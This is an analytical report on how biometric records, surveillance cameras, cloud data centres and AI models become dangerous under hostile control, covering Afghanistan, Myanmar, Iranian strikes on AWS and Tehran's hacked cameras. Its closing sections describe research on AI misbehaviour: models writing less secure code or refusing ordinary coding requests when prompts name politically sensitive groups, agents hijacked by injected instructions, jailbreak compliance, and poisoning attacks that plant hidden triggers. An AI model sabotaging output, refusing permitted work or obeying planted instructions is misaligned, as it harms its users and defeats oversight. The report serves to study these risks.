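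The journalist Annie Jacobsen reported that the Pentagon aimed to enrol 80% of Afghanistan's population, but nobody has shown that it came close. The Pentagon's central database held at least 2.5 million records from the country, which has about 40 million people, according to Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*. The Afghan government had other databases, which it built with foreign money for purposes such as stopping payroll fraud and issuing identity cards.

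| System | What it held | After August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| HIIDE, the US military's handheld scanners | Fingerprints, iris scans and photographs; at least several thousand profiles on each device | The Taliban captured some |
| Afghan police and army biometric database | 8.5 million records | Disputed |
| Army and police pay system | 500,000 to more than 700,000 people, with at least 40 details about each | Disputed |
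| National identity system | Fingerprints and iris scans of about 9 million people | In Taliban hands |
| Civil service database | Fingerprints, iris scans and face scans of 420,000 employees | In Taliban hands |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' biometrics, families, home addresses and cars | Probably in Taliban hands, according to the judges |

The Intercept first reported the capture of HIIDE devices in August 2021, citing current and former US military officials. EFF, an American digital-rights group, notes that some sources thought the devices would be of limited use because they stored their data remotely. But two US military officers told Human Rights Watch that both versions in use stored profiles on the device, including profiles of Afghans working for the Americans and the agency each one worked for. Afghan War News lists a December 2022 *New York Times* report that German security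 researchers found fingerprints and iris scans on a US military biometric device they bought on eBay for $68.

The fate of the two largest security databases is still unclear. *U.S.-built databases, biometric data a potential tool of the Taliban* (Bajak, 2021) quotes the chief engineer of the Pentagon's biometrics office, who said the 8.5 million records had been erased with military-grade software before the American withdrawal. Four years later, *The Independent Policy Review* (Rimmer, 2025), a study for the British government, stated that all the former government's biometric data was believed to have passed to the Taliban. Rimmer, a retired official with a background in intelligence, does not mention the reported erasure, and his description of the databases relies partly on a magazine article from August 2021. The engineer had direct knowledge, but he was speaking for an institution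 that a leak would have badly embarrassed.

The pay system was especially dangerous because it named soldiers' relatives and the two people who had vouched for each recruit. Accounts also conflict on whether the Taliban could get into it. A UN employee assumed they could get into every government system, but technology officers at the two ministries reportedly lost access a week before Kabul fell and believed the Americans had removed the servers.

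The Taliban could get past encryption by finding someone with a password. A court administrator told a judge that the Taliban had ordered him to hand over his password for the criminal case files. A person familiar with another system told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had detained two senior staff of the company that maintained it to force the company to keep it running, but that the company refused. American veterans and analysts expected Pakistan's intelligence service to help the Taliban with the captured devices, but nobody has published evidence that it did. The Taliban claim to have issued about 9 million electronic identity cards since taking power, which suggests that they can run the national identity system.

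### How the Taliban used the records

The best evidence of harm concerns ordinary personnel files. Human Rights Watch found that between August and October 2021 the Taliban used employment records left by the old government to identify former soldiers and police for arrest and execution. Reports from 2016 and 2017, before the takeover, also describe Taliban fighters stopping buses and using fingerprint scanners to identify members of the security forces, whom they then killed.

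Evidence about the Taliban's use of biometrics since the takeover is more limited. A former commander said that Taliban fighters detained him for 12 days in November 2021 and scanned his irises with a HIIDE device, which he recognised from his military training. They told him they would kill him if the scan confirmed that he had been in the military, but it found no match. If his account is right, the Taliban could operate a device within three months of the takeover, but either the data they searched did not include him or the search failed. Other judges told Human Rights Watch that fingerprints had exposed a colleague at a passport office, but they had learned this from a messaging group. A Taliban commander boasted to a news site that his unit was using the scanners to search national databases for journalists and human rights workers. He may have said this to frighten them.

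In February 2022 a leak at Britain's Ministry of Defence exposed details of about 18,800 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain because of their work with British forces, and of their relatives. Applications meant to get people to safety could now identify them to the Taliban. The government kept the leak secret under a court order that banned anyone from reporting even the order's existence, and secretly brought people to Britain.

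Rimmer concluded in June 2025 that the leaked file was unlikely to change the danger much. He found little evidence of a revenge campaign, and thought the Taliban cared more about who opposed them now than about people's former jobs. They also had plenty of other data, and in many communities people already knew who had worked for whom. The government ended the secrecy the following month, after a review found that the Taliban probably already had the key information in the file (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025).

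United Nations figures also suggest that the killings were most frequent early on. The UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2026) reports that the UN mission recorded 218 killings of former officials and security personnel from the takeover to June 2023, about ten a month. In the six later quarters for which there are figures, up to September 2025, it recorded 41, a little over two a month. The motive is rarely established, and the counts are probably too low because the Taliban have suppressed the press. The counts may also have fallen partly because many of the people at risk had fled. An Afghan human rights group, using its own methods, documented a rise from 83 killings in 2023 to 91 in 2024.

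In a survey of 231 people whom Britain had told about the leak, 200 reported threats and 49 said that a colleague or relative had been killed. The Home Office points out that these people were about 1% of those affected, and that nobody has verified that the leak caused any of the incidents. The survey can't establish how much harm the leak did. Rimmer argues that one more file adds little because the Taliban already have so many, but this could be true of each file even if together they make it much harder for people to hide. His finding about what the Taliban want also covers only the spring of 2025, and the leadership could change its priorities within a week while still holding the records.

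### Myanmar's Safe City cameras

On 14 December 2020 the authorities in Naypyidaw, Myanmar's capital, switched on 335 cameras in eight townships. The cameras were part of a "Safe City" project, which the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi presented as a way to fight crime. Their software scanned faces and licence plates and alerted the authorities to anyone on a wanted list. The army overthrew the government on 1 February 2021 and gained control of the cameras and the list.

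On 13 February the junta suspended three sections of the country's privacy law, as Human Rights Watch explained a few weeks later. Police no longer needed two witnesses when they searched a home, or a court order to carry out surveillance or hold someone for more than 24 hours. The law had never specifically protected biometric data.

Huawei, the Chinese company that supplied most of the equipment, told Human Rights Watch that it had provided "standard ICT infrastructure equipment", that the recognition software belonged to other vendors, and that it had no part in operating the system or storing the data. It did not make clear whether it had sold the cameras without the software or had subcontracted the software. Huawei's answer may reduce its responsibility, but it would not reassure people in Naypyidaw, because a supplier with no role in operating the system has no obvious way to stop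 a new government from using it.

In July 2022, Reuters' *Chinese-built surveillance systems spread across junta-ruled Myanmar, including hundreds of Huawei cameras* reported that local authorities had begun camera projects in at least five cities since the coup, in addition to five cities where the previous government had installed or planned systems. One source said the junta wanted cameras in cities in all 14 states and regions. This information came from three people involved in the projects, and Reuters could not see the tenders or check the installations.

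It is harder to show that the cameras led to arrests. DW's *How Myanmar's junta uses Chinese surveillance technology* (2022) quotes a democracy activist in hiding who saw more arrests every day and found large strikes harder to organise. By then, a monitoring group had counted more than 14,800 people whom the junta had arrested, charged or sentenced. But neither she nor the group linked a particular arrest to a camera. Phil Robertson of Human Rights Watch, also speaking to DW, predicted that the junta would follow opponents to safe houses. The police would have little reason to reveal how they found someone, so the absence of a documented case is weak evidence that the cameras led to no arrests.

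### From limited purpose to hostile use

In all three countries, officials collected data for a limited purpose, the data was centralised, and control of it suddenly passed to people who could use it against those enrolled. The order of these steps varied. In the Netherlands, the occupiers did much of the centralising by having more than 500 municipalities send their forms to one office. The Afghan government had been centralising its data for years. On 3 August 2021, twelve days before Kabul fell, it boasted on one of its websites that biometric data would link all civil servants to banks and phone companies "under one umbrella".

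The time between a government losing control of a system and its hostile use also varied. Deportations from the Netherlands began 26 months after the invasion. The Germans had other reasons for waiting, but the register's lack of information about grandparents delayed them for much of 1941. The Taliban were using employment records within eleven weeks, because soldiers' files already contained the information they wanted. In Myanmar, the military only had to add new names to the existing wanted list.

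A hostile government can also gain control of records without a coup or an invasion. EFF describes the Berlin police's files, which came to hold more than 12 million records on people who had been born in the city, lived there or passed through. Before 1933 the police were fairly tolerant of gay people by the standards of the time, but the Nazis took over the files after Hitler was lawfully appointed chancellor. EFF concludes that often the only protection is to collect less. But collecting less can also mean losing benefits, such as the help these systems gave Afghan women in registering land and getting bank loans.

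### What face recognition and AI add to old records

To use a HIIDE device, the Taliban first had to catch someone and hold a scanner to his eyes. A camera with face recognition can identify a person in a crowd without his knowledge. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and treats two faces as the same person when their numbers are close enough. It can do this with photographs taken years earlier, so an archive of passport or identity-card portraits can become a watch list even if the officials who built it never intended to use face recognition.

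Face recognition weakens one of the few defences people had, which was to hide their profession. When a former deputy commander registered for Afghanistan's national identity card, he gave his occupation as farmer because he feared that the Taliban might one day read the file. Five of the six judges whom Human Rights Watch interviewed also hid their profession. Face recognition could match the commander's identity card portrait to an old photograph of him in uniform. The Taliban may already have such photographs, since Afghans who resettled in Britain told Rimmer's team that the Taliban rely heavily on social media to identify people. There is no public evidence that the Taliban have run this kind of search.

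AI also makes processing old paper records much faster. In 1941 Lentz's office took several months to copy the Dutch registration forms onto cards, even with 25 extra typists. If a current model needed ten seconds to read each of 160,000 scanned forms, one copy would finish in under 19 days and twenty copies in under a day. AI could also check every answer in a database for contradictions at once. Lentz's office made this kind of check on marriages. About 18,900 Jews had said they were married to non-Jews, and the office doubted the number and made them declare it again. Only about 9,500 had done so by the end of November 1942, and those who qualified were exempt from deportation. Tammes suggests that without the original count, thousands more might have been considered for exemption.

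Records become more dangerous when a government can combine them. The Afghan Supreme Court's payroll listed each judge's car and licence plate. A pursuer with only the payroll would know which car to look for. A government that connected it to cameras like those in Naypyidaw could see where the judge drives and, if the system had kept old recordings, where the judge drove before the takeover. A foreign state that broke into the cameras could learn the same things.

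Villagers know a good deal about their neighbours, and in Kavala and much of Afghanistan a new government may have learned little from a database that local people couldn't have told it. Face recognition helps a new government most in cities, where people who have fled their home district can hope that nobody knows them.

Face recognition also makes mistakes, and their consequences depend on who is in power. Suppose that 100,000 people walk past the cameras in a day and 20 of them are on the wanted list. If the software recognises 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it produces 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Until February 2021, police in Myanmar needed a court order to hold any of these people for more than 24 hours. The junta then suspended that rule, which allowed police to hold everyone flagged for longer without a court order, including the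 people flagged by mistake.

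## How a new enemy can attack or exploit a deployment

In Afghanistan and Myanmar, new rulers gained control of identity systems by overthrowing the governments that had run them. A deployment can also become dangerous if a third state attacks the system or secretly reads its data, even when the recipient's government stays in office and the supplier keeps all its promises. During the Iran war of 2026, Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Israel had reportedly spent years watching Iranian officials through Tehran's traffic cameras.

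### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and storage to banks, companies and governments, which use them for work ranging from payrolls to AI models. It opened data centers in Bahrain in 2019 and in the UAE in 2022, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Both countries host American forces.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by firing drones and missiles at its Gulf neighbours. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE, and another drone came down near one in Bahrain. Late the next day, Amazon confirmed damage to all three data centres (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research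 institute (UNIDIR), no documented military operation had deliberately targeted commercial data centres before. The Bahrain drone may have been aimed at something else nearby.

The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, 2026), and people in the UAE also lost access to food-delivery apps. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that another strike hit an Amazon site in Bahrain at the start of April, a day after Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps threatened American technology companies in the region. Amazon would not comment on that strike, but its whole Bahrain operation went offline that month.

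A ceasefire followed, and fighting resumed in July. On 21 July the Revolutionary Guards announced that their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) noted the next day that nobody had confirmed the claim, and that the outage was not evidence for it because the service had been down for months. A week later, Bloomberg examined independent images from European Space Agency satellites and found damage at two sites, in Zallaq and Askar (OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*). The images support the claim that Iran hit the sites, but they are too coarse to show whether it destroyed them. The Guards' description of the Askar site was also not quite accurate, because the Bahraini telecoms company Batelco runs the facility and hosts Amazon's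 equipment there, according to ICT Business.

On 15 September Amazon gave up on restoring data stored only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of the three "availability zones" that make up its UAE region (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them. Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones and replacing damaged equipment, and promised updates on the UAE within months and on Bahrain in early 2027.

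Availability zones are separate groups of data centres that protect a service against accidents by letting it continue when one group fails. A fire at a Strasbourg data centre in 2021 took more than 3.6 million web pages offline (Opinio Juris, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, 2026), but a customer with a second zone could have kept running through a fire like that. War can destroy several zones at once. As an invented example, suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance a year of being lost to an independent accident. The chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million. If there is also a 1% chance each year of war with a state that can reach all three, and such a war would destroy them all half the time, the chance of losing everything rises to about 0.5%, some 5,000 times higher. The protection therefore depends heavily on the zones failing independently. After Iranian drone strikes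 on its data centres, Amazon admitted that the damage had gone beyond what its multi-zone services could withstand, according to Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026).

### The Abu Dhabi campus

In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the $30 billion first phase of the AI campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi. The video included a map of the site, whose location was not yet public. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the map was accurate and that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had been attacked by Iran during the war.

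The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from September, cites six people who said the UAE was revising its AI data centre plan after Iranian attacks. Instead of a single 26-square-kilometre campus, it would probably build a network of data centres around the country. Officials were considering putting some of them underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The new design also included air defences. G42 said work was progressing as planned and details were always under review. Reuters could not find out how close the new plan was to being final or what it would cost.

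The UAE therefore appears to have kept the project but changed its layout. The first phase should still go ahead with extra protection. Private investors may be harder to reassure, because insurance for data centres has become much more expensive and some insurers no longer want the risk, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent.

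### Why a commercial data centre becomes a target

Armed forces rent computers from the same companies as everyone else. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion Pentagon contract called the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, told CNN that data centres aren't labelled as holding military data, and that the same building can serve both military and commercial customers.

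Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. It argues that the cloud serving Gulf banks was therefore also processing targeting data. That may be true of AWS as a whole, but it doesn't show that the data centers in Bahrain or the UAE processed any of that data. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, found no public information that any military was using them. US rules normally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on American bases. If American forces used the Gulf sites at all, they more likely did so to get faster answers by running AI close to the fighting than to store secrets.

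An owner's nationality can be enough to make a building a target, whatever is inside. Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that they planned to hit, including some belonging to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. G42 was one of only two non-American companies on the list. It had given up its Chinese hardware to get chips from American partners, a decision that persuaded Washington to trust it. Responsible Statecraft attributes G42's place on the list to its choice of those partners.

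Data centres are also expensive to lose and easy to hit, and a few cheap drones can put one out of action. Iran was attacking refineries, oil exports and tourist sites to make the war costly for the Gulf states, several of which are relying on AI for their future after oil. Operators design data centres to withstand hackers and natural disasters, but defending them against missiles is harder because the largest are the size of small cities and, as UNIDIR notes, hard to hide and extremely costly to protect.

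Iran's explanations varied. State television said the March strikes were meant to find out what the centres did for enemy forces. In July the Revolutionary Guards cited Amazon's work for American military intelligence, but also called the attack retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests Iran may have wanted several effects at once, or simply to show what it could do. If retaliation was the main motive, excluding military customers would not have protected the centres.

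The UAE and Bahrain had no quarrel with Amazon or Washington, but they were hit because Washington was at war with someone else, in a campaign that Gulf governments had not openly endorsed and had privately worried about. A recipient's list of potential enemies should therefore include the supplier's enemies. The supplier's other customers may also draw attacks. Israel's signals intelligence unit reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, which was not at war. UNIDIR warns that a state trying to deny its enemy such services may feel compelled to strike far from the battlefield, in neutral countries.

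### Whether military use made the centres lawful targets

The Intercept (2026) quotes the international law scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos, who said that an army may target a data centre used solely or mainly for military purposes, and that one supporting the Pentagon's cloud contract falls in that category. In *Bombing Clouds* (2026), Anne-Marie Buzatu argues more cautiously that commercial data centres supporting military AI may qualify as targets in some circumstances. The digital-rights group SMEX maintains that data centres should not be lawful targets, but wants governments and operators to take precautions to keep them from becoming lawful targets.

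The law of armed conflict sorts every object into one of two classes, military objectives and civilian objects, and forbids attacks on the second. An object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions at the time of the attack:

- Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage.

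The wording comes from a 1977 treaty that Iran, Israel and the United States never joined, but lawyers accept the definition as binding on all states. Just Security's analysis stresses that a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon does not satisfy the first condition. The particular building must be doing military work or be reasonably expected to do it. Kalpouzos's argument therefore applies to a centre that handles the Pentagon's work, wherever it is, but not to every Amazon building.

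An attacker also has to establish that a target is military before striking it. The prevailing view is that an object counts as civilian if there is doubt, so bombing a data centre to find out whether it was military would be unlawful. The strikes on the Gulf sites broke the law if no military was using the sites or about to use them. Otherwise, their legality depends on how the expected harm to civilians compared with the military gain. Just Security could not determine whether the strikes were lawful because too few facts are public.

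Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains that, under the usual reading of the rule on lawful targets, neither damaging the enemy's economy nor pressuring it to negotiate can justify an attack. The United States reads the rule more broadly and accepts attacks on objects that sustain a war financially, such as oil for export, although most states reject this. Iran could use the American argument to justify attacking a data centre whose owner earns money from the Pentagon.

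American doctrine would also help Iran justify strikes on shared buildings. The United States and Israel treat a building in partial military use as one target, so an attacker weighing the harm does not have to count damage to civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross says that damage does count. Even under that view, losing access to a bank account counts only if it leads to something worse than inconvenience, such as hunger. Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object". If it isn't, the permanent loss of customers' records in Bahrain might not count.

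The July strikes look harder to justify than those in March, because a building no longer used for military purposes becomes civilian again. Amazon's Bahrain service had been offline since April, so it was probably not supporting American operations in July. To justify the attack, Iran would need evidence that other equipment at the sites was in military use, or that American forces would use the sites after repairs.

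Governments that put military work on shared computers must also take all feasible steps to protect civilians, such as using separate buildings. South Korea has a data centre solely for defence, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Israel says commercial clouds give its forces computing power that a state-owned centre could not. That may be right, but the other customers in the building share the risk and may not know that military work is done there.

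For someone judging a deployment, the law matters less than what a hostile government believes or finds useful to claim. NDTV noted that the UN Security Council voted 13–0 on 11 March to demand that Iran stop attacking its neighbours, but Iran hit Bahrain again three weeks later.

### Tehran's traffic cameras

On 2 March, two days after an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the Financial Times reported that Israel had had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years. The News' *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026) reprinted the account. Two people familiar with the matter said the cameras sent encrypted images to servers in Israel. One camera near Khamenei's offices was particularly useful because it showed where his officials' bodyguards and drivers liked to park their own cars.

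Software helped turn pictures like these into a file on each guard, with his address, working hours, route to work and, most usefully, the official he usually protected. Intelligence officers call this a "pattern of life". A guard is easier to follow than the official he protects, and his arrival at work shows where that official is likely to be. Israel also analysed billions of pieces of data using social network analysis, a mathematical method that finds the important people in a group from the links between its members.

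Accounts differ on whether Israel's reported use of hacked traffic cameras in Tehran to track Khamenei involved AI. The Financial Times account refers to "complex algorithms" and to automated tracking that once required laborious checking by eye. *Israel hacked Tehran's traffic cameras to track Khamenei*, in Hürriyet Daily News, rephrases this as "artificial intelligence", which is plausible but more specific than the original. Some automation was certainly needed, because a thousand cameras produce 24,000 hours of video a day, which would take 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts to watch.

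Khamenei might well have died even if Tehran had had no cameras. The cameras were one of hundreds of sources, and the most concrete information about his meeting that morning came from a human CIA source. Information from hacked cameras and phone networks indicated that the meeting was going ahead. Israel also interfered with about a dozen phone masts near the offices, so that the guards' phones seemed busy to anyone trying to warn them. Khamenei was not in either of his two bunkers.

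All of this comes from unnamed people, many of them current or former Israeli intelligence officials, and Israel benefits if Iran distrusts its own equipment. But they gave much of the credit to an American spy, and people inventing an Israeli hacking success would have had little reason to do that. The general method is also well established. Iran hacked security cameras in Jerusalem during the 2025 war to see damage that Israeli censors had kept off television. That same year, more than 20 agencies warned of a Russian campaign to break into cameras at logistics and technology companies, according to the trade magazine Security Management.

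The Week (2026) reported that Tehran's cameras were also part of the system Iran's government uses to identify and track protesters and opponents. Tracking people this way requires connected cameras that record constantly on most streets. The same coverage lets an intruder follow officials, and the streets around a leader's offices are probably among the best covered in the city. A system built to protect the government thus helped an enemy find its leaders, without the government being overthrown or falling out with its supplier.

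### Who would gain by destroying it, and who by reading it

The two cases suggest asking of any deployment which states would gain by destroying it, which would gain by reading it, and whether each of them could do so. The answers often differ. Those in the following table are judgments, except for the reported actions of Iran and Israel.

| Deployment | Who would gain by destroying it | Who would gain by reading it |
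|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Gulf data centres | Iran, to hurt the United States and its partners | Any intelligence service interested in Gulf banks, companies or ministries |
| Tehran's traffic cameras | Opponents of the government, who could then move about unseen | Israel, to follow officials |
| The air-surveillance model | A hostile neighbour, just before an attack | The same neighbour, for years beforehand |

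A state that can read a system's data usually wants the system to keep working, so a recipient that checks only whether its systems are running will notice a drone attack but not spying. Israel had no reason to break the cameras while they were useful, so Iran could not tell from their normal operation whether they were safe. In the air-surveillance example, a neighbour with access to the recipient's requests could learn which of its aircraft the model fails to identify, and send those first. It might not interfere with the model until the morning of the attack.

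The check on destruction also complicates the recipient's choice of where to run the model. Running it at home prevents the ally from cutting off access but puts the model within reach of the neighbour's missiles. Suppose the neighbour would destroy a data centre in the recipient's country in 60% of wars, but one in the ally's country in only 5%. Suppose also that the ally would suspend the service in 40% of wars, independently of any attack. The recipient would then lose the model in 60% of wars if it ran it at home and in 43% if the ally hosted it. Hosting abroad is the better choice in wartime if the chance of suspension is below about 58%.

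That comparison covers only wars that the recipient is in. If the ally goes to war with a state that can attack its data centres, the recipient could lose its air surveillance even though it isn't fighting. If the ally has built data centres on the recipient's territory, as Amazon had in Bahrain, the ally's enemy may attack the recipient as well.

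## Whether the model itself performs differently under new political conditions

A model may start giving wrong or harmful answers after a political change, even if nobody attacks the data centre or cuts off the service. This can happen with the same trained parameters, because the world the model has to describe, the words in its instructions, or the pressure on the officials who ask it for advice has changed.

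### Outdated training

A model that classifies aircraft as friendly or hostile learns from past flights that people have labelled. Distribution shift is any gap between those examples and the conditions in which the model is later used. Common causes include new aircraft types and bad weather. A change of alliance is harder to handle because it can change the correct label for a flight that looks exactly like those in the training data.

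Suppose 1,000 aircraft approach the recipient's border each month. A hostile neighbour flies 100 of them, a partner state flies 200, and other friendly operators fly 700. The model labels 95% of each group correctly. Then the partner turns hostile. In the last column of the table, the originally hostile neighbour has also made peace with the recipient.

| | Before | Partner turns hostile | Partner turns hostile, old enemy makes peace |
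|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Hostile aircraft labelled friendly | 5 | 195 | 190 |
| Friendly aircraft | 900 | 700 | 800 |
| Friendly aircraft labelled hostile | 45 | 35 | 130 |
| Correct labels | 95% | 77% | 68% |

When the partner turns hostile, the model misses 65% of hostile aircraft, up from 5%. If the old enemy has also made peace, the screen still shows 95 of its aircraft as hostile each month, and an air-defence crew could shoot one down.

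The regular check against 100 old radar tracks can expose secret degradation by the supplier, but it would miss this failure. The model would still match about 95 of the 100 stored answers, because those answers are out of date in the same way as the model.

Engineers can prevent part of the problem by having the model identify only the type of aircraft and keeping the types that belong to enemies in a separate list, which an officer can edit in a minute. This fails when both sides use the same type of equipment. In 1982, Britain and Argentina both had Type 42 destroyers, so correctly identifying a ship as a Type 42 would not have shown which side it belonged to.

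The list also can't help if the former partner, now an enemy, changes how it flies. Its pilots used to file flight plans and answer the radio. Now they come in low with their transponders off, and if the two air forces once trained together, they may know what the recipient's radar operators look for. The model was trained on few flights like these, so the 95% no longer applies even to identifying the type of aircraft.

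A change in the share of flights that are hostile also matters, even if the model stays equally accurate. In a quiet month with 10 hostile aircraft among 1,000, the model would raise about 59 alerts, and only 16% would be correct. In a war with 500 hostile aircraft among 1,000, 95% of its alerts would be correct. Duty officers who had spent years learning that most alerts are false would have to unlearn that quickly.

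### Political words in the prompt

Some models give worse answers when a request mentions a politically sensitive subject. The best-known evidence concerns DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The American security company CrowdStrike tested whether political words affected the code that R1 wrote, and reported the results in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The researchers combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of an opening instruction. The instruction named the customer, such as a bank, a cybersecurity company in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs, although this had no bearing on the task. They sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model, and used another AI model to grade the code for security flaws.

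R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when no customer was named, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is a rise of about eight percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its most extreme results, because it gave the rate for the Tibet customer but not for, say, Taiwan or Hong Kong. There is some statistical support for his suspicion. Each version of the instruction received 250 answers, and the Tibet version produced 68 vulnerable ones, compared with the 47 or 48 expected at the baseline rate. If answers were independent, chance alone would produce a rise that large in about two of 120 comparisons. But CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun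 Gong, a religious movement that China bans, led to significantly less secure code, which is better evidence than any single percentage.

R1's refusals are harder to attribute to chance. It declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in some of these cases it planned the code in detail there, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without DeepSeek's app or filters, so the refusals must come from the trained parameters.

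People disagree about why the code got worse. According to Uren, the Republican congressman Darin LaHood took the result as evidence that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, also presented it as part of a threat of foreign influence and cyber espionage. CrowdStrike itself thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to follow such rules may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things in general. Researchers have seen similar side effects, called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow subject makes its conduct worse on others.

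CrowdStrike's explanation seems more likely. A saboteur would want a flaw he could find and use, but eight more insecure answers per hundred, in unpredictable places, would be hard to exploit. The cause makes little difference to the user, whose software is less secure either way.

R1 has had this weakness since its release, but it affects customers only when their prompts contain the sensitive words. A ministry might use such a model to write customs software for three years without mentioning anything the Chinese government dislikes. If the ministry's country then joins naval patrols in the South China Sea, its programmers will start describing that work in their prompts.

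### Whether newer models do the same

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports a similar experiment from May 2026 with four newer Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, with increases of 130%, 20% and 5%. The largest increase was in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, according to SimIS's summary of the study, also titled *What's in America's Code?*. Neither the fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, nor Claude showed a decline in quality.

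A 130% increase is much larger than anything CrowdStrike published, but the study has weaknesses. The researchers could score only 1,016 of their 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, because the models refused so many requests. With five models and dozens of conditions, that leaves few runs for each comparison, and a 5% rise could easily be noise. Booz Allen is also a large US defence contractor, and its report recommends keeping untrusted models out of government systems.

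Its test of refusals is better designed. It used pairs of requests that differed only in the country, such as a tool to detect Chinese government hackers and the same tool for Russian ones. A model that refuses to help American agencies should refuse both. The Chinese models helped with the Russian versions and refused the Chinese ones, which suggests that the refusals depended on the subject of the request rather than the customer. Booz Allen's technical appendix says this happened "in all cases", but it also gives average refusal rates for China-related tasks that range from 8% to 80% across the four models. The pattern is probably real, though less uniform than the text claims.

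The US government has published its own evaluations through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks:

- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had slipped into their work. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and gave away passwords.
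- The same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The first two are general weaknesses, so they would help a Russian or Iranian intruder as much as a Chinese one. Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the evaluation to announce that "American AI dominates". His department clearly wanted to promote American products, but a gap between 94% and 8% is too wide to dismiss for that reason.

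Testers can easily miss a model's political behaviour if they don't test it in the language in which it will be used. NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An embassy that tested it only in English could miss this censorship and then use the model to summarise Chinese newspapers.

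Evaluators can also test a different version of a model from the one in use. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on subjects sensitive to China to DeepSeek-R1 and a group of mostly Western models. R1's answers differed significantly from the others, but the Amazon-hosted version's did not. On 100 questions about American politics, neither version differed notably from the group. A result for one service therefore need not hold for another that offers a model under the same name.

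A political failure may also look like a technical fault. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent summarising research on DeepSeek's censorship stopped partway with the message "An unknown error occurred". Most users would try again or call technical support.

### Hidden triggers and how far inspection can find them

R1's sensitivity to Tibet was probably an accident of training. Someone can also plant a trigger on purpose, so that a model works normally until a particular word or phrase appears in its input. The supplier may not know about the trigger, because developers train large models on text from millions of websites and outsiders can write some of that text.

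*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that planting a trigger took nearly the same number of malicious documents in models of different sizes. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, so the largest models would be protected by the volume of their data. The models were trained from scratch and ranged from 600 million parameters and 6 billion tokens (word fragments) of training data to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. Because the largest model had about 43 times as much training data as the smallest, the malicious share needed was roughly 43 times smaller.

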